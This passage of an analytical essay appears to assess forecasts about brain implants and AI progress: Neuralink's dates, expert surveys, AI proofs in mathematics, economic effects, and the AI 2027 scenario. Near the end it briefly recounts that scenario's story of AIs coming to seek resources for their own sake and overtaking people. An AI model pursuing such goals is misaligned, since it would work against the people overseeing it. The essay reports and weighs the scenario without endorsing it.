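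In 2017, Musk said the date depended heavily on when regulators gave approval and on how well the devices worked for people with disabilities. These conditions excuse his forecast less than the condition about funding excused Drexler's. Neuralink decided when to apply and what safety evidence to collect, so it was responsible for some of the regulatory delay.

Others gave quite different forecasts at the time. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam told Wait But Why that it might be 50 years before people got implants for reasons other than disability. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* predicted only that Musk's date would be wrong. That prediction looks right so far, although it is usually easier to predict that an ambitious date will be missed than to name a better one.

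A better forecast was possible for the medical product. Reuters cites NeuroPace, whose epilepsy implant won final FDA approval 16 years after the company started. At the same pace, Neuralink would win approval in 2032. One company is a very small sample, but a forecaster in 2017 could have looked up several others, and four years would then have seemed extremely short.

### High volume

In August 2024, when two people had Neuralink implants, Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he hoped for ten by the end of the year. Only one more person got an implant in 2024. There were 12 users in September 2025 and 21 in late January 2026.

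On 31 December 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026 and move to automated surgery (Reuters, 2026), but he gave no number. The head of a competing company, quoted in The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push for high volume*, took "high-volume" to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising towards the low thousands.

By late November 2026 Neuralink was reporting "30+" participants. Even if that meant 39, it had added fewer than two a month since January, slightly below the rate of the previous autumn. The forecast has failed by any measure that matters to patients, though Musk could say that he promised only to produce the devices, and a factory could be making them faster than surgeons implant them.

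The November figure comes from *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026), which also reports that the FDA has allowed Neuralink to begin a trial called LINK. The company describes it as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end, and success would not guarantee approval.

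Musk made his longest-range and boldest forecast in 2024, when he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would have Neuralink implants within 20 years, according to PC Gamer's *In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that hundreds of millions of people will*. The number of users would have to double about every nine and a half months for 18 years to grow from 30 to 200 million by the end of 2044. It grew more slowly than that in 2026, while the company was still small and had far more volunteers than places.

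### Rivals, and the first implant on sale

Neuralink gets most of the attention but has rarely been first. Synchron, which threads its device through a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull, got FDA permission for a human trial in 2021. By then, Blackrock Neurotech's Utah arrays had been in people for years. Paradromics is also developing implants, as are Precision Neuroscience and Science Corporation, both started by former members of Neuralink's founding team.

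NEO, the Chinese implant that was the first approved for sale, has only eight electrodes, which rest on the membrane around the brain without entering it. It helps people with spinal injuries grip objects with a motorised glove. A regulator will find it easier to approve a simple device that does one useful thing safely, so the number of electrodes was the wrong basis for predicting which company would have the first product.

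The speech record did not come from Neuralink either. Harrell's arrays are of a type that dates from 1992. The main change was in the software, where neural networks replaced simpler decoding methods.

Musk's promises may still have sped up the field. Investors put $531 million into brain-computing start-ups in 2021, nearly four times as much as in 2020. The head of Paradromics told Kahn and Vanian that he could not have funded his company in the same way if Musk had not made the field seem normal. Early forecasts of cheap telephone service may have helped bring it about in the same way. A forecast can bring a technology closer even if its date is wrong, though patients who relied on the date are no better off.

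### A line and a curve from the same two points

Musk's dates were largely a matter of judgement. Other forecasters have used measurements, but these can mislead too. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) gives an example from Singularity enthusiasts. People could send 2 bits per minute from brain to computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006. If progress continued at this rate, the enthusiasts argued, the link would be as fast as speech by 2020. The 2002 report on converging technologies had also suggested that such links might sometimes replace talking.

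"This rate" could mean two things. If the speed rises by a fixed 9.5 bits per minute each year, it reaches 173 bits per minute in 2020, or about 3 bits per second. If it grows by a constant factor, it multiplies by 20 every four years. There are three and a half such periods between 2006 and 2020, so the speed reaches 40 × 20^3.5, or about 1.4 million bits per minute (roughly 24,000 bits per second). Both calculations fit the two measurements perfectly, but the second result is about 8,000 times the first.

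Neuralink users had reached about 10 bits per second by January 2026. A straight-line projection would have given just under 4 by then, which is too low but much closer than the figure of over 2 million that a constant growth rate would have given. The speed doubled every 11 months between 2002 and 2006, but has doubled only about every five years since.

Nordmann counts eight bits to a letter, so conversation at 140 five-letter words per minute takes 5,600 bits per minute. At constant growth, brain-computer interfaces would have reached that rate in 2012. Whoever forecast speech by 2020 must have expected growth to slow, but progress was slower still. Harrell's 56 words per minute in the mid-2020s was about 40% of the speed of conversation.

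Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right, and when the first is small, a slight change in it greatly alters the forecast. If the 2002 figure had been 10 bits per minute and the 2006 figure still 40, constant growth would have led to about 85 bits per second in 2020. Raising the first measurement by 8 bits per minute cuts the forecast by a factor of 280. People who extrapolate the time horizons of AI systems have more data points, but they also have to choose a curve.

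Nordmann's explanation of what was wrong has held up only in part. He thought the critical limit was how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit, which made the process far more tedious than speech. Neuralink says that after a few minutes its users stop thinking about their hands and the cursor goes where they want. One of them uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day, and Harrell has sometimes used his for 12 hours at a stretch.

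But Nordmann also wrote that a true link between mind and machine would require much more knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. Progress since then supports him, because the successful systems have avoided the problem by decoding attempted movements. Relying on movements may also limit their speed. Neuralink's users can already point about as fast as other people do with a mouse, and they could go much faster only by deciding more quickly where to point. Musk nevertheless wrote in October 2026 that within a few years the implant would be faster than the fastest human speech or typing.

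### Counting neurons

The most careful extrapolation in this field concerns the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that this number had doubled about every seven years for five decades. According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, their best estimate of the doubling time was 7.4 ± 0.4 years, based on 56 studies. They expected researchers to reach about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio judges that this has largely come true, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine in animals.

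That forecast covered only about two doublings. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and getting from 1,000 to that number would take 26.4 doublings. At 7.4 years each, that is about 195 years, or until about 2221. The uncertainty in the doubling time alone gives a range of 184 to 206 years. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gives a later estimate by Stevenson of six years per doubling, which shortens the wait to 158 years. None of these dates is credible, because the trend would have to last for another century and a half or more. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled at least 26 times since the 1960s, but each doubling took only about two years.

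Neuralink's team had a smaller number in mind, telling Wait But Why that an interface recording a million neurons could change the world. Reaching a million from 1,000 takes ten doublings, which would last until about 2100 on the old trend. If the number doubled every 18 months, like transistors on a chip, it would take 15 years. Musk's dates for healthy users therefore seem to require the number to grow faster than the old trend, unless healthy people would want a much simpler device.

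A different recording method could outpace the electrode trend. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, report that researchers had recorded a million neurons in a mouse at once, nearly 80 years before the electrode trend would reach that number. The researchers used a microscope and molecules that light up when a neuron is active, but the light changes much more slowly than the neuron fires, so the timing is coarse. In people, the method would also require putting such molecules into brain cells and finding a way to see deep into a much larger brain.

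In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) considered using molecules inside each cell to record its activity. This method could cover a huge number of neurons, but in its usual version researchers have to remove the tissue to read the record, so that version would be no use for controlling a computer.

The trend could also slow down. Every electrode displaces some tissue, and electronics in the skull must not overheat the brain. Wait But Why calculated that a million electrodes of the kind available in 2017 would be the size of a baseball. Software also has to match each spike to the neuron that produced it, which gets harder as the recordings grow. Nordmann points out that chip makers kept their own trend going partly because the whole industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. Makers of brain implants have far fewer customers to pay for such a plan.

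It is also unclear how much the extra neurons would help. Stevenson and Kording tested how well the activity of some neurons predicted the spikes of others. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded, so going from 100 neurons to 10,000 would help about as much as going from 1 to 100. They expected even these gains to level off eventually. Decoding speech is a different task, but Harrell's 256 electrodes suggest that useful devices can arrive long before whole-brain recording. The neuron count is therefore a poor guide to when patients will benefit, though it is a good guide to what neuroscientists can measure.

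### What the engineers expect

Specialists who build these devices are hopeful, but they give few dates. In the roadmap by Grill and colleagues, Cynthia Chestek and Yiwen Wang write that the next few decades are likely to bring rapid progress. They expect wireless implants with more channels to be useful for speech and computer control straight away. Later, an implant might stimulate a paralysed person's own muscles so the person could move several joints at once. They also think that within ten years, wireless sensors less than a millimetre across could become small enough to sit closer together than wired ones can.

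Chestek and Wang expected speech to be the first clinical use, but China has already approved NEO, which helps with grip. They were also concerned that researchers nearly always tested decoders in tightly controlled conditions with trained staff on hand. Harrell's two years at home are a strong exception. Even a cautious expert account can go out of date within months in a fast-moving field.

Chestek and Wang also see an economic obstacle that Musk's forecasts leave out. Each use now under study would help a fairly small number of people, while companies have so far made implants only for larger groups, such as people with deafness or Parkinson's disease. Speech implants alone may not support a business. Chestek and Wang hope to spread the cost over other medical uses, and mention early research on memory and mood. They don't forecast when, or whether, healthy people will want an implant.

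That last question may matter more than the engineering. Harrell's alternative to an implant was speech that others could hardly understand. A healthy office worker already has a keyboard, a voice and a phone. Few such people will accept brain surgery for an implant unless it is much better than these.

### "If" and "when"

Nordmann's deeper objection is to how people discuss the effects of such devices. In a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, he criticised arguments that begin with an "if" and continue as though it were a "when". For example, someone says that if implants could read thoughts, employers might use them to check on staff, and then concludes that society must decide now how to protect employees' thoughts. By then the "if" has disappeared, and anyone who asks whether such an implant is possible seems to be avoiding an urgent moral question.

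He argued in 2008 that, as a result, the public debates imaginary problems and neglects real ones. The field has many real problems. In 2020 the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving several hundred people with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair. A neuroscientist quoted by Kahn and Vanian said that without changes to the health system, the average disabled patient would never get the kind of implant Neuralink was developing. These problems affect people who have implants now or could use one soon, and the public can discuss them without forecasts of telepathy.

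Mental privacy is worth attention early, while rules are still easy to change. Wait But Why warned in 2017 that hackers might steal thoughts from a brain interface or even plant them. Musk told the blog that other people would not be able to read a user's thoughts, because "you would have to will it". That was a forecast about the technology's effects, and researchers have since tested part of it. In 2025 a team at Stanford reported that implants in speech areas of the brain could pick up some words that people only imagined saying. The team also tried a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password. Such a safeguard is much easier to add before a device goes on sale than afterwards.

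Some questions about brain data are no longer hypothetical, including who may keep recordings and what else they may do with them. UC Davis Health describes Harrell's 3,800 hours as by far the largest recording of its kind from one person, and Neuralink has trained its decoders on 50,000 hours of brain data. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its supreme court relied on this change when it ordered a headset maker to delete a former senator's data. Its advocates had more advanced devices in mind, but the court applied it to one already on sale.

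Nordmann's objection is therefore stronger against speculation that is useful only if the forecast comes true. One example is a debate about whether linked minds would lose their individuality, since nobody knows how to link minds. Rules about consent, security and the ownership of recordings, however, are worth having even if implants never do more than move cursors and produce speech.

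## Surveys and panels on AI, checked against 2025 and 2026

Early predictions about AI came mostly from people who had chosen to publish a date. Since 2016, researchers have also asked large groups of AI specialists standard questions, including many specialists who would never have volunteered a forecast. Most of the answers are about events decades away, but AI improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that we can already check some of them.

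### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who also found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions, led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Her team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and added three more and a journal in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, summarises the December 2024 results, which came out only in September 2026.

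| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, even if nobody uses them. The definition excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

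Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and her colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

When opinion is divided, a few respondents can move the date at which the average probability passes 50% by decades. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers are certain that a machine will arrive by 2035, and the other 49 are certain that it won't arrive before 2100. The average probability passes 50% by 2035. If two of the 51 change their minds, it doesn't pass 50% until after 2100. Real opinion is less extreme, but on the question about occupations it comes surprisingly close to this split. *How should we analyse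 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%.

Because response rates were low, the researchers who replied may not be typical of those invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the team addressed this by paying respondents about $50 and saying in the 2023 invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. It also reports that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end.

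Some of the remaining bias probably makes the dates too late. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI sooner than others but were less likely to reply. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because these companies publish less than they used to.

A bigger weakness is that the respondents are experts on AI rather than forecasting. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

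### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 survey attracted attention because the forecast date for HLMI had moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year. But its respondents gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Slow employers and cautious regulators can't explain the gap, because both questions were only about what would be feasible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected people to have such machines and leave them unused for several generations.

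Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so individual researchers weren't contradicting themselves. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question about occupations after answering several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and after being asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than people thinking about "tasks" in general.

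A much smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. People asked for the years at which HLMI would reach fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked for its probability by fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away. In the individual answers that Adamczewski tabulated, the median answer was 20 years when people were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

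A third approach gave a date close to the first. Respondents estimated how far their own areas of AI had come towards human level since they started work. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations, using medians instead of averages, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was unsure whether medians were better than averages, but much more confident that reports should show how widely the experts disagreed. The middle half of the experts gave chances between 1% and 60% by 2048. News reports quoted 2047 far more often than 2116, so most readers saw neither the disagreement nor the later date.

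We can therefore learn little from the dates, since a different question could move them by decades. The change from one survey to the next is more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. If researchers had learned nothing new, their median date for HLMI should have moved later as the years passed without it, as the median of the five-to-thirty curve does. Instead it moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 18 years earlier by the end of 2024. The biggest jump came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Something changed the experts' minds, but three revisions are too few to show whether they reacted too slowly or too much.

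### LEAP, and what the company leaders say

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts five or six new questions to the same people roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

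The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Their records are mostly on political questions that resolve within a year or so, and that experience may not help much with questions about 2040.

LEAP asked about AGI in April and May 2026, defining it as an AI system that anyone can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

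The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing on AGI this century. They gave a 20% chance that it would not, so the date with an overall 50% chance must be later than 2050. That is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. The experts put the conditional probability at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, which makes the overall median about 2057.

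LEAP's definition is in some ways easier to meet than HLMI's, because the system doesn't need to do physical work and can cost more than a person. Yet the panel's date is later than 2042, the year AI researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024. Both groups are well informed, but they seem to disagree by more than their definitions can explain.

Some of LEAP's questions ask experts to predict what the panel will say in future rather than what will happen. This lets the institute settle questions that have no official answer, but the results are easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues reported a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best fit a "rapid progress" scenario, in which it does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute later corrected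 this to say that the experts had expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. An expert could expect that while being sure that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario.

The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI much sooner. When LEAP began, their dates for human-level or superhuman AI ranged from 2026 to 2029. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

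Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, uses a lower bar called "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In November 2026 he put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was keeping his forecast for human-level AI, a lognormal curve with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. Most forecasters whose AGI dates have passed had to move them later, but Legg hasn't had to yet.

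Company leaders know about models that outsiders haven't seen, but they also need investors, who like early dates. LEAP's experts have less inside knowledge and less to gain. The short-term forecasts that can already be checked give some idea of which group to trust.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing math problem comparable to the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved by the time of the survey. The researchers' median date was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

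The actual wait was less than two years. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the effort took 88 hours and used thousands of AI agents in parallel. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, and a computer checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several major results that AI helped produce within ten days.

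In 2023, the date by which the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving was about a sixth as far away as the date by which they gave it a 50% chance. If their answers about mathematics were equally spread out and followed a lognormal curve, they gave a solution within two years roughly a 3% chance.

LEAP asked a similar question in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. For 2027, the median was 10%.

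When something happens that a panel gave a 10% chance, that is evidence in favour of forecasters who gave it a higher chance, though one such event doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. Here the evidence favours a forecaster who gave a 50% chance by 2027 over LEAP's median expert by five to one. Hardly anyone gave it that high a chance, though Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

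Even so, one forecast about the same event might not resolve for some time. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish its proof. Only 17 people had made a forecast, and their median date was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count, since a mathematician guided the AI, and journals can take years to review a long proof. Someone who predicted 2029 could turn out to be right, even though AI had solved the mathematics by 2026.

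The AI researchers also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. AI has since produced the proofs, but it's far from clear that it can write the novel. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof automatically, so AI can learn from millions of attempts, while nobody has an automatic test for a good novel.

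### Who came closest on capabilities

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table adds two forecasts from LEAP's own reports. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the time horizon, which here is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would take.

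| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | LEAP experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of the year | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Time horizon | Todd: 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
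| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, per year | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies, per year | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Undecided in October, but perhaps too high |

Todd concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were the main group that expected progress to be too fast, and they were only slightly off. Todd suggests that anyone would have done quite well by assuming that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

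If we stretched Hassabis's two to three years in the same way, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. That takes Todd's rule well beyond the much shorter forecasts he based it on. It may be much easier to predict the next model when a half-finished version is already in the laboratory than to predict one that depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

Todd isn't a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he counts his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2027. Of his five formal forecasts, three had results within his range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

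Todd attributes the errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. Forecasters like him picked numbers halfway between the fast trend and the old one, but the fast trend continued. He had also expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

Most of the misses in the table share one cause, which is that AI as a whole sped up. Musk's missed dates for human trials also shared a single cause. The results are good evidence that most people underestimated progress in this period, but much weaker evidence that they always will. If progress slows in 2027, forecasters who have just learned to trust the fast trend will overestimate it.

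Many of the experts seemed to expect a slowdown even in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The best model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Even if that task length then doubled only once a year, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The record had just doubled in under three weeks, when METR added a new model.

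Superforecasters, whose forecasts had been among the slowest on Todd's list, were ahead of the experts on this question. Since the previous summer, they had also revised their view of AI's overall importance more than the experts had. They may be quicker to change their minds, which would fit how they earned the name, but one survey isn't enough to show that.

### Forecasts of the economy

The same forecasters were much more accurate about the economy. Most expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who had agreed with them, found that they were right.

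US data from late 2026 mostly support him. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, Axios reported in November, which is unusually fast. But some of that growth came from companies' spending on building AI, and much of the rest came from ordinary consumer spending. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. If AI were making workers much more productive, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

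Workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 could be the first year on record in which their share is below half. The share had been falling for decades before chatbots came into use, so it's hard to say how much of the latest drop is due to AI.

In the older studies, such as Wise's, forecasters were worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself. Here they did better on the effects, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting effects. The US economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year, whatever people invent, so anyone who always predicts similar growth will usually be right. Some forecasters may also have been right by luck, if they expected little economic change because they wrongly thought AI would improve slowly.

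A better test is to ask what would happen to the economy if AI did improve quickly. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues did this in a 2026 survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, published in the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, summarises the results. Respondents considered three scenarios for AI up to 2030. The slow one would add almost nothing to growth, and the moderate one 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. In the rapid scenario the gains would be substantial, but only people in the AI industry expected growth of more than 4% a year. The newsletter suggests that they were partly promoting their own business. One quarter of 4.3% growth doesn't prove them right, since quarterly growth often differs a lot from growth over a year.

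The forecasts of modest growth are easier to understand given how little work involves AI. According to Todd, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected about 4%. LEAP's median expert expected 18% of US work hours by 2030. Suppose a person produces 15% more in an hour with AI's help. The economy would then produce about 0.9% more than it would without AI if people used it for 5.7% of hours, and 2.7% more if they used it for 18%. Spread over five years, the increase from 0.9% to 2.7% would add just under 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which is easy to miss in the data.

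LEAP's experts didn't expect mass unemployment by 2030 either. Their median forecast was that white-collar jobs would grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

### Slow diffusion or a late jump

Forecasters can explain the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects in two ways. The first is that new technology always spreads slowly. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that personal computers were invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most jobs used them. Employers have to buy the technology, train people, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and more capable AI doesn't remove all of these steps. On this view, the effects will eventually be large but spread over so many years that no single year looks unusual.

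The second explanation is that the effects are small because AI can't yet do whole jobs reliably, and that larger ones will come quickly once it can. Suppose a report takes an analyst six hours to write. AI can draft it in a minute, but the analyst needs four hours to check the draft, so the firm saves only two. Better drafts may save a little more. But once the firm decides that nobody needs to check them, it saves all the remaining hours at once. An economist who extrapolated from the first two hours saved would have badly underestimated the effect.

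Mathematics is a special case because computers can check proofs. This may explain why AI's achievements there came so early and why they are a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would also add almost nothing to GDP.

Alexander's own forecast partly reflects both explanations. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also forecasts a "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. The gap could be short if AI becomes very good at helping firms to adopt AI, since personal computers could not help firms to adopt them. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than computer makers' revenue did at the same stage.

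LEAP's experts also expect much larger effects later. In spring 2026 they rated AI on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of historical importance. On average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity, including a 35% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. These forecasts are compatible with either explanation, since electricity took decades to change how factories worked.

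The economy has changed little as of 2026, but both explanations led people to expect that, so it doesn't favour either. We can start to tell them apart when AI can do most office work without supervision. If growth is still around 2% five years after that, the case for slow diffusion will be strong. If output per hour jumps within a year or two, people reassured by today's figures will have had very little warning.

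## AI 2027: one forecast revised in both directions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how AI could overtake people within three years. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They moved their forecast dates later twice in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, and published much of their reasoning.

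### What happens in 2027

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario, in which AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

AI 2027 is set in that year because most of its authors thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely time for AGI to arrive, so the year in the title is a mode rather than a median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was later. Readers who mistake 2027 for the median will think every later date means the forecast was pushed back.

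The story's details were much less likely than its dates. In the story, the AIs come to want resources and other things useful for almost any goal for their own sake. Lifland recalled in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had given that outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Nearly all the later revisions are about when AI will arrive rather than what it will do.

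The authors have forecast several milestones, which are easy to confuse.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI as productive as a leading company's programmers would be if all were as good as the best, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each |
| Automated coder | The company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
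| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work |

The authors usually use "AGI" to mean the last of these, which is a much higher standard than the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### How the model works

The authors' dates come partly from a computer model and partly from their judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the version they released in December 2025, which has three stages.

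The first stage predicts when AI will take over programming by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length an automated coder would need, which is itself a guess. METR reports the horizon at both 50% and 80% reliability. The forecast then moves the date later because companies may not be able to keep buying chips and hiring people at the present rate, and earlier because AI may speed up AI research.

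The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster programming speeds up research only to a point, because a company has a limited number of chips to run experiments on. AI with better research taste gets more out of each experiment.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. This produces an explosion if AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months and make research about a thousand times faster. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years.

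The authors used roughly 0.7 in April 2025. By December their median was 1.2 when they counted only improvements in taste, although each doubling still took less time than the last in 38% of their simulations. Extra chips would shorten the doublings. Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the authors describe the others as intuitive guesses.

### Later, then earlier

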